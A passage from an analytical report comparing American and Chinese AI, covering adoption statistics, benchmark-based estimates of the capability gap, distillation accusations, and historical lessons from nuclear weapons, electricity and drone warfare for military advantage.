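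This is useful support for Ding's account because he did not choose the countries for their histories. But people may use home computers for games, so computer ownership is an indirect measure of the productivity gains his theory is about. Causation could also run the other way, since universities have more reason to teach software engineering where people already have computers.

### Counting AI users in 2025

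Researchers, companies and governments count AI use in very different ways, and a country's position depends on the method.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates how much of the code contributed to GitHub, the largest website for sharing software, is written by AI, using a program trained to recognise such code. This measures the intensity of AI use directly, but only among programmers who publish on GitHub, which many Chinese developers do not use.

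Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI, based on activity on its own software, adjusted for people who use other systems. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, surveys people about their use of generative AI. The US Census Bureau and Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, survey companies.

| Source | What it counts | Date | United States | China | Elsewhere |
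|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who is using AI to code?* | Share of new code on GitHub that AI wrote | 2024 | About 30% | Between 12% and 24% | Germany, France, India and Russia between 12% and 24% |
| Microsoft | Working-age people who use generative AI | Second half of 2025 | 28% | About 16% | United Arab Emirates 64% |
| China Internet Network Information Center | People who use generative AI | June 2025 | Not covered | 36.5% | Not covered |
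| US Census Bureau | Companies that use AI in any part of the business | December 2025 | About 18% | Not covered | Not covered |
| Eurostat | Companies with ten or more employees that use AI | 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | European Union 20%, Denmark 42%, Romania 5% |

The two figures for China differ by a factor of more than two. Microsoft probably undercounts AI use on Chinese phones and apps, while a survey counts anyone who says they use AI, however rarely. The wording of a question can change the result just as much. The Census Bureau's figure was about 10% until late 2025, when the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function rather than only in producing goods or services.

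The United States leads in AI models, but by Microsoft's count, more than twenty countries had a larger share of people using AI in late 2025. The United States was ahead in AI-written code, which is a deeper kind of use, but other countries have been closing that gap.

In poorer countries a small group of professionals does most of the work with AI. Economists have matched conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from January 2025 to February 2026, to occupations in more than a hundred countries. By their estimate, virtually all the gains in Uganda and Cambodia go to such a group, while in Australia and Britain more people share them. One reason to expect this to last, according to *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, is that most of the gains come in knowledge-intensive services, such as finance and law, which poorer countries have few of. Poorer countries also have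 weaker digital infrastructure and fewer people with the skills to use AI. But enrolments in generative AI courses on platforms such as Coursera grew twelvefold between 2023 and 2025, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025).

### Would China adopt AI faster?

Anthropic treats adoption as one of four fronts in the competition, along with the intelligence of models, their distribution abroad and political stability at home. Its evidence that China would adopt AI faster is mainly government policy, specifically the AI+ Initiative and Beijing's emphasis on "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. Under the Initiative, the government wants AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets don't show how much AI is actually being used, and local officials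 who have to meet them may be tempted to count publicity projects.

In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, Ding argued against the claim. He has said for years that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is better at producing new technology than at spreading it. His main example is cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power and software over the internet. China has strong providers such as Alibaba Cloud, but its businesses are half as likely as American ones to use the cloud. Cloud use is a good indicator of AI adoption because most companies use AI models through the cloud, and a company that keeps its records on paper or on a single office computer has more to do before a model can help it.

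In a 2023 article, he compared China's world rankings on different indicators of innovation and found that it averaged about 14th on its capacity to produce new technology and about 47th on its capacity to spread it. He also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. That count is now old, and more than 500 Chinese universities have since gained approval to offer degrees in AI.

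WIPO's patent data also fit Ding's view. American inventors reuse 70% of new combinations of technical knowledge from China within five years, while Chinese inventors reuse less than 5% of those from the United States. The difference is so large partly because the United States has produced many more combinations, so reusing most of them would take far more work.

The best evidence that China can spread a difficult technology quickly comes from physical goods. In 2024 almost half of the new cars sold in China were electric, compared with about a tenth in the United States, according to the International Energy Agency. Electric cars need a new charging network, which usually slows adoption, but they spread quickly in China, where the government paid for infrastructure and manufacturers competed on price.

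Robots are a weaker example than they first appear. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, which was 54% of the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States. But China has at least eight times as many factory workers, so the two countries were adding robots at roughly the same rate per worker. That rate is still high for a country with much lower wages, where employers save less by replacing each worker. However, most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, so a factory can have thousands of them without using anything like a modern AI model.

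China therefore seems likely to move faster than the United States where the state or a few large manufacturers can drive adoption, and more slowly across ordinary businesses, which employ most people. If Ding's history is a good guide, adoption by ordinary businesses matters more for long-run economic power. It might matter less in a war, because a government can direct AI towards arms factories and cyber units without waiting for small companies. But Ding doubts that China does this especially well. In a forthcoming study he finds that it lags significantly behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff efficiently between the military and civilian industry.

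The most important objection to Ding's evidence, made in a reader's comment under his newsletter, is that he gives too little weight to AI improving massively in a short time. Ding addresses this possibility in the newsletter itself with an experiment at OpenAI, in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. They had to redesign their jobs around supervising AI agents, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad output. Ding expects a whole economy or army to take much longer to make such changes. His example will be less persuasive if newer models need less cleaning up, and it shows little about what a much more capable system would need.

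Better AI would not necessarily favour China, though. Even if it made up for China's shortage of engineers, companies would need a great deal of compute to run it. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. China could then hardly use AI more heavily than the United States, however quickly its companies wanted to adopt it, so Anthropic's scenario of faster Chinese adoption depends on the controls staying loose.

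## Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI

American and Chinese models are easier to compare than how widely each country uses AI, because anyone can give two models the same test. Even so, estimates published since 2023 put China anywhere from a couple of weeks to 14 months behind. They vary both because the gap changed over that time and because researchers measure it differently.

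### Turning scores into months

A lead in months is the time since the leader's best model was last no better than the follower's current best. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates the American lead over China for each day using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of tests into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI treats scores within one point as equal.

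OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat it on the index until May 2024. The measured gap grew by one day each day during those 14 months, then fell when the Chinese model appeared. A figure quoted shortly before a Chinese release will therefore be larger than one quoted a week later, even if researchers in both countries have been working at a steady pace.

Points on the index convert only roughly into months. The best American models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate an 8-point gap would equal about seven months. But since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and only four months, also according to Epoch AI. This can happen because the top score rises in jumps. When a follower has just matched the leader's previous model, its lag in months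 is the age of the leader's newest model, however many points that model gained.

The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), borrows a method from exam statistics. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that a model solves a task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of the task. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then looks for the older American model whose θ is closest to the Chinese one's. On its published scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

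### Why the estimates disagree

When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it was the most capable Chinese model the centre had evaluated. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Some of CAISI's scores show how both conclusions were possible:

| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
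|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Only to a few outsiders | 79% | 63% | 46% |

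These models score about the same on mathematics and science tests, because all of them get nearly every question right. A company that chooses such tests can truthfully report a tie. The differences are much larger on the harder tests, including the hacking puzzles, which are public.

Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data, and companies can train on tasks that closely resemble the test. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so no company could have trained on it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same pattern in another Chinese company's model. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6. Training on test-like data would explain this, but so would a weakness at longer tasks that standard tests don't include.

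CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so it has some interest in showing that China is behind. It committed to its tests before it saw the results, but its choices still affect the answer, because it gives a fifth of the total weight to hacking, where American models are especially strong.

Tests based on real work can also show a wider gap. In an experiment described in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as analysing data and drafting short research reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

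Models that companies have built but not released also distort the comparison. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. No Chinese model had passed o3 on Epoch AI's index by December 2025, so at the end of 2025 China was eight months behind counting from o3's release and a year behind counting from its announcement. Anthropic also limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but American companies have had more reason to, because they built the most dangerous ones first. Comparisons of released models therefore probably understate the American lead.

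For ordinary users, though, the tests can overstate the American lead. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards before testing their hacking ability, which the public can't do, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. A user may therefore get less help with hacking from a stronger American model than from a weaker Chinese one.

### The gap since 2023

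Epoch AI's comparison, which ends in December 2025, found an average gap of seven months, ranging from four to 14. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China as once up to five years behind, far more than Epoch AI's maximum.

China gained most of its ground before February 2025. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, uses approximate scores read off Epoch AI's chart. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 points by November 2025.

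The narrowing looks smoother on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Fortune (2026), using figures from Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that the best American model led the best Chinese model by more than 300 points in May 2023, which means that voters would prefer its answer at least 85% of the time. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, so voters would prefer its answer about 56% of the time.

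Stanford also gave that lead as 2.7%, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%, "the lowest on record". These percentages mean very little because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the 2.7% would become about 1.6%, but each model's chance of winning a vote would stay the same. Voters may also miss differences between models on tasks they can't judge, such as writing a working attack on a browser.

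In July 2026 the gap briefly seemed to have closed. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's web design tests. Kimi K3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general ranking and cost 40% less. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that China had caught up.

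In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted Moonshot's published test results. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests but beat Fable 5 on only 12. SCSP reports that Kimi K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index and Fable 5 scored 163, a gap of about four months at the usual pace of progress.

Kimi K3's hacking results were much weaker. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American centre CAISI, tested models on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. On average, the best American models turned 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did this with none. Its overall hacking score is uncertain because it comes from this one set of tests, but failing on all 41 flaws is hard to explain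 as bad luck.

Estimates since then still show a gap. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was about where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 169 on Epoch AI's general index, 11 points above Kimi K3. In late November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

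| Source | What it compares | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models, general index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| Flanders-China | Kimi K3, general ability | 2026 | A couple of weeks |
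| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Ahmed | Chinese models in general | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

These figures can support opposite conclusions. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported CAISI's view, based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, that Chinese models were falling further behind. But UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The simplest reading is that China caught up quickly until January 2025 and has mostly been four to nine months behind since then, with no clear trend.

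### How DeepSeek followed o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released early versions of o1, its first reasoning model. It had trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. OpenAI hid most of the model's reasoning from users, partly to make copying harder. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025.

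R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's small September model, o1-mini, scored 137, and the full o1, released in December, scored 143. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's September models in four months, but did not come within a point of the full o1 until it updated R1 in May 2025, five months after the full o1's release. Alibaba was faster with a weaker reasoning model, QwQ, and released a preview of it 11 weeks after OpenAI's September models.

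Forethought pointed out that the announcement of o1 was enough to help rivals, because they learned from it that longer reasoning worked. Rivals can get this kind of proof without doing any work, and it is almost impossible to keep secret once a product is on sale.

DeepSeek then published a paper explaining how it had trained R1 by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check, and it let anyone download the model. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed, so American companies can study China's best work more easily than Chinese companies can study America's. Open weights help the rest of the world catch up with both countries more than they help China catch up with America.

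### Distillation, staff and theft

Distillation is the channel that American companies complain about most. Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, published in February 2026, covered three companies. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of another 28.8 million. SCSP breaks the totals down:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
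|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

The Alibaba campaign ran for about six weeks through almost 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy human customer could easily match, so heavy use alone doesn't identify such accounts. Some developers reach American models through "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of Anthropic releasing it.

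Anthropic's counts measure how much companies tried to copy its models, but not how much the copying helped them. DeepSeek, whose R1 did the most to close the gap, has by far the smallest total, although it may also have used other companies' models. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers made real advances of their own, and that test scores can't show which advances were copied.

Kimi K3 provides some indirect evidence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's hacking results fit the accusation. A model trained on another model's answers should be weakest where that model refuses to answer, and American models often refuse to write attacks. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, which could produce the same weakness without distillation.

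Distillation can't take a follower past the model it is copying, and it can't start until that model is released. It works best for a country content to stay a few months behind. If American companies stop distillation, the effect on the gap will be the best available test of how much it mattered.

Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. In early 2025 Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, moved to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lead its basic research on AI. A new hire like Wu can tell colleagues which ideas failed, information that companies rarely publish. Theft can transfer knowledge faster. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. Stealing a finished model's weights would close the gap for that model at once, though running it would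 still take chips.

### What could widen the gap

Compute is the most obvious American advantage. One estimate is that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China is also more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain, according to research reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Chinese companies are not limited to Chinese chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reported that DeepSeek had adapted V4 to run on Huawei chips, but American officials believe it trained the model on smuggled Nvidia chips. CFR noted that DeepSeek's paper on V4 doesn't mention the training chips, although its paper on the previous model did. According to Stewart, trade data suggest that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

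China's shortage of compute has not so far produced an equally large gap in ability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used nearly 90 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1. The two models came out within a month of each other, and Grok 3 scored slightly lower on the index. The most likely reason is that R1 was trained to reason and the tested version of Grok 3 was not. The compute comparison leaves out the experiments each company ran before its final training run.

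If a better method can make up for that much compute, export controls on chips would hold back any single Chinese model less than their supporters hope. Knowledge is harder to keep out of a country than chips, and a Chinese company that learned the right methods might build a model close to the frontier with the chips it has.

But finding better methods takes compute too, which is why Anthropic expects the country with more chips to extend its lead. More compute helps the United States find new methods first, and how long China waits for them depends on how quickly it can copy them. A better algorithm also makes every chip more productive, which benefits the country with more chips most. The comparison of R1 with Grok 3 therefore weakens the case that chip controls can stop China from building a good model, but not the case that they slow Chinese discoveries and limit how much AI China can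 run.

Faster progress at the frontier could mean that the same delay leaves a follower further behind. By Epoch AI's figures, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A follower seven months behind would trail by about 8 points at the faster pace and 3.5 at the slower one. But at first the gap narrowed to about 3 points, because DeepSeek learned to build reasoning models within four months.

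The index doesn't show another speed-up of that size in 2026. Its highest score rose from 154 in November 2025 to 169 in October 2026, close to the usual pace. The index would miss any speed-up in models that companies have not yet let anyone test.

### What a number of months leaves out

A single figure for the lag averages over abilities that differ greatly in importance. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was among the best models in the world at designing web pages, but it completed none of the browser attacks that American models completed half the time. In the British and American evaluators' 32-step simulated attack on a company network, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, so a measured lag can also miss an ability that the follower has but can't use reliably. Because the simulated network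 had no defenders, the results are a poor guide to attacks on a well-protected one.

Measures of the frontier also leave out price, though a hospital or a small company may prefer a cheap model that is eight months old to an expensive new one. On seven sets of CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, and it was cheaper on five of them.

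A lag also doesn't measure how much AI a country can run. Two countries with identical models would be zero months apart, but if one had ten times the compute, it could run ten times as many copies at once to write software, look for security flaws or do research on the next model.

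## Military edge: evidence from weapons history, recent wars and war games

A better AI model gives a country no military advantage until somebody turns it into something that soldiers or hackers can use. The claim that losing the AI race means facing a stronger enemy therefore has four steps:

1. A country develops a better model than its rival.
2. Engineers use the model to make a better weapon, targeting system or hacking tool.
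3. The armed forces get the tool in useful numbers and learn to fight with it.
4. The country wins a war with it, or frightens the rival into backing down.

Tests of American and Chinese models are good evidence that one country can have a better model, and that a better model is a better hacking tool. They can't show whether an army would get such tools in useful numbers or win with them. The evidence on those questions comes from older weapons, recent wars and war games.

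### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet test on 29 August 1949. No lead in AI has been so complete, since a country a few months behind still has capable models of its own. American officials hoped to gain politically from the monopoly, and according to Turchetti, a historian of science, they used the bomb and the knowledge behind it in diplomacy, especially against the Soviet Union.

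The atomic bomb worked badly as a threat. In 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviets kept stalling. Molotov answered with dismissive jokes of his own to make clear that Byrnes would win no concessions this way, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. The historians Craig and Radchenko think that Hiroshima at first hardened Stalin's policy, according to a Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*.

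The nuclear monopoly also gave Washington limited usable force. The figures here come from *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on Soviet behavior in those years. The United States had two warheads in 1945, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Until mid-1948 it had only 30 to 35 bombers that could carry them, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could prepare two a day, so getting 50 ready would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack in late 1948, no crew hit its target. American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun continental Europe in two to six months, and thought that defeating it would require raising a large ground force as well as bombing.

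Soviet leaders still feared an American nuclear attack and avoided direct confrontation until 1948. Stalin gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan, pulled his troops out of Iran by May 1946, and dropped his demands on Turkey when it refused them with American and British support. In June 1948, he cut the land routes to West Berlin, although the American nuclear monopoly would last another 14 months. When the Americans and British supplied the city by air, he accepted defeat rather than use his much larger army.

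The bomb probably contributed to this caution, but few Soviet documents are available, and there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a nuclear response when they planned the blockade. The Soviet Union had also just lost more than 20 million people, which gave it other reasons to avoid a war. At most, the record supports the claim that the monopoly helped stop Stalin from taking more territory. It did not make him give up Eastern Europe, which he already held, or stop him from building a bomb. A government with more bombs and fewer scruples might have won more concessions, so the case is weaker evidence about what a ruthless leader in AI could do.

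The United States kept a large lead in nuclear forces after its monopoly ended. In June 1950 it had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft to carry them, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way flights. The Korean War began that month and ended three years later in a stalemate.

The United States also misjudged how long its nuclear lead would last. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Gordin, collects American forecasts from the time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years to make a bomb in secret. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years. In September 1948, the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953 and the earliest was mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 11 months later.

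Groves had more secret information than other forecasters but made one of the worst forecasts. He knew that his organisation controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, but he didn't allow for Stalin's power to make an impoverished country put the bomb first. Forecasters also kept saying "five years" without specifying whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or bombers that could reach America. Gordin sees the same two problems in AGI forecasts, because companies keep their results secret and nobody has defined exactly what is being forecast.

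### Why some weapons are hard to copy

The United States held its atomic monopoly for four years but has led in stealth aircraft for decades. In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz explained such differences by arguing that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it.

Innovations that fit existing habits spread quickly if they are cheap, but only to rich countries if they are expensive. If an innovation is cheap but requires organisations to change how they work, young organisations adopt it first, and established powers can fall behind. Leads last longest when an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, as with large aircraft carriers, which very few navies have learned to operate.

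Horowitz's theory implies that a lead in AI would last longer in some uses than in others. A hacking model that a small team can run from existing computers is cheap and requires little reorganization, so a rival could adopt an equivalent as soon as it had one. Drones that fly in coordinated swarms are also fairly cheap, but an army has to retrain its soldiers and change how it gives orders before the drones are much use.

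In a 2019 article on stealth aircraft in the journal *International Security*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that weapons have become so complex that imitators can no longer work out how to make them by looking at them. Before the First World War, Germany needed about three years to answer Britain's new battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, with a similar one. The American air force had an operational stealth aircraft in 1983, but China's J-20 didn't enter service until 2017. In the meantime, Chinese hackers had stolen American designs, and Serbian forces had shot down a stealth aircraft in 1999, which let foreign engineers examine the wreckage. Gilli and Gilli's explanation is that the hardest knowledge to acquire comes from years of designing, building and testing such aircraft, and engineers can't get it from stolen files.

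A thief with suitable chips, however, can run a stolen AI model at once. But a weapon that uses AI also needs sensors, engines, secure communications and crews. The Gillis' argument therefore gives reason to expect a long lead in a complete weapon system, such as a pilotless fighter aircraft, but little reason to expect one in the model inside it.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) quotes a 2018 article in which Horowitz wrote that AI made for commercial use would probably reach armed forces around the world quickly. This would make a first-mover advantage hard to keep and could narrow the military gap between the United States and China. He added that AI might not spread this way if the most useful military AI came from secret military research, or if compute cost too much for all but the richest countries.

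Ding and Dafoe, who directed an AI governance research centre at Oxford at the time, disagree with the expectation that followers will catch up. They argue that a country behind in a general-purpose technology can easily buy a single machine, but can use the technology throughout its armed forces only if its civilian industry is strong in it.

### How electricity changed armed forces

Ding and Dafoe tested their argument on electricity, mainly from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. Many people then expected an electric weapon that would win wars. In 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would flash over hundreds of miles and consume everything in their path. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did much to electrify his fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

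Nobody built the electric rays, but radio became one of the most important military uses of electricity. British officers could follow German ships at sea by listening to German radio traffic, which helped defeat the U-boats. Electricity also ran searchlights, moved ammunition and let one officer fire all of a battleship's guns together, though none of these uses would have looked decisive alone.

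The changes came slowly:

| Technology | Starting point | Widespread use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 | 1914 | 26 years |
| Radio in the German air force | Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 | 1938 | 50 years |
| Submarines in the leading navies | The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900 | 1913 | 13 years |

Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, a weapon with few other uses, to show that general-purpose technologies take longer. The comparison depends heavily on the starting point. The British fleet first carried radio sets in 1900, and from then the navy needed 14 years, almost the same as for submarines. Better evidence for a long delay is that radio and other electrical equipment kept reaching new branches of the armed forces for decades. Radar, which became one of the most important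 weapons of the Second World War, relied on a property of radio waves that Hertz had found in 1888.

The American navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Before radio, captains out of contact with land made their own decisions. Commanders who now choose targets could similarly resist an AI system that recommends them.

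Electricity also helped countries at war through their factories. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Russia's navy pioneered the jamming of enemy radio in 1904, but the country's electrical industry was too weak for its forces to benefit fully from electrification. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

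If AI follows the pattern Ding and Dafoe describe for electricity, the country with the strongest civilian AI industry would gain the most, but over decades and mostly in communications, logistics and manufacturing. They rely mainly on that one case, though, and AI might spread faster than electricity did because it could help train the people who use it.

### "Weeks, not years"

Anthropic disputes the idea of a slow transition, arguing that a government could field capabilities such as autonomous targeting, vulnerability discovery and swarm coordination in "weeks, not years". In a footnote to his ChinAI newsletter, Ding traced this claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing, testing and evaluating new equipment has shrunk to weeks.

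Many changes to weapons in Ukraine take only weeks. When the enemy learns to jam a drone, engineers adjust its software or radio, and the new version soon reaches the front. But the army already has these drones in large numbers and crews who know how to use them. Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024, many with Chinese parts, and needed several years of war to reach that scale. A country that wanted to field an entirely new kind of weapon would have to build the factories first.

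AI also plays a smaller role in those drones than headlines suggest. People fly most of them by remote control, and AI mainly helps to steer a drone over the last stretch, when jamming breaks the radio link. Russian and Ukrainian forces have also avoided jamming by controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables. Ding argues that claims about AI in drones are often exaggerated, and that engineers still have many problems to solve before such drones can work on a large scale. Still, Arbel and Tokson report that both countries deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without a human's explicit permission.

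Rapid weapons development also helps the country that is behind. If a new version reaches the field in weeks, the enemy can capture one and copy it almost as quickly. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had turned its many brief leads in drones into victory by the end of 2025, after almost four years of war.

Azerbaijan used drones to take back much of the territory around Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces in 2020. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, cites Azerbaijan in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) as a country that gained by adopting drones early. It had bought its most important drones from Turkey and Israel, and it won because it had many of them and Armenian forces had poor defences against them. Its victory is therefore better evidence that adopting a technology gives a military edge than that inventing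 one does.

The wars of 2025 and 2026 offer few clear tests of whether having worse AI puts a country at a military disadvantage. The Associated Press reported that Israeli officers used AI to sort through intelligence before Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. American forces attacked Iran that month and again in 2026. But Israel and the United States also had stealth aircraft and far better intelligence than Iran, so it is hard to say how much AI added. A clear test would need two countries with similar forces but unequal AI.

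### First access to a model that finds software flaws

Better AI models improve hacking faster than other military capabilities, because a model that can find software flaws can be used without manufacturing anything. The best-documented example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used for its security repairs in April 2026. Anthropic quotes a Chinese analyst who compared China to someone still sharpening swords while the other side had set up a machine gun.

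Ding concedes in ChinAI that Anthropic's warning about a Chinese company building such a model first is partly valid, because Chinese regulations require companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government. But he cites a study that found the rules unclear about who has to report and how serious a flaw must be. The study also questioned whether the responsible ministry could handle all the reports.

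The larger dispute is whether such models help attackers or defenders more. Ding isn't convinced that attackers gain more, and points out that many of Mozilla's systems were already fairly well protected, according to its account of the work. He cites a 2019 paper in which Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that the answer can change as both sides invest more.

A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker finds a share a of them, and the defender finds and repairs a share d. If they search independently, the number of flaws that the attacker can use is:

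usable flaws = 100 × a × (1 − d)

| Who has the better tool | Attacker finds | Defender repairs | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| The attacker only | 50% | 10% | 45 |
| The defender only | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| Both, much improved | 99% | 99% | 1 |

As tools improve on both sides, they help the attacker at first and the defender later. In the meantime, getting a tool first matters a great deal, because the same tool leaves 45 usable flaws if only the attacker has it and 5 if only the defender does. Anthropic gave the model to defenders before releasing it widely, which is the safer order.

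The calculation leaves out defenders' delays in installing repairs, the biggest practical difference between the two sides. A browser updates itself within days, but many hospitals, water companies and power stations run old software that is repaired slowly or never. Attackers can also study a published repair to find the flaw, then attack everyone who has not installed it. But if both sides use similar models and find the same flaws, the defender's repairs remove more of the flaws the attacker has found than the calculation predicts.

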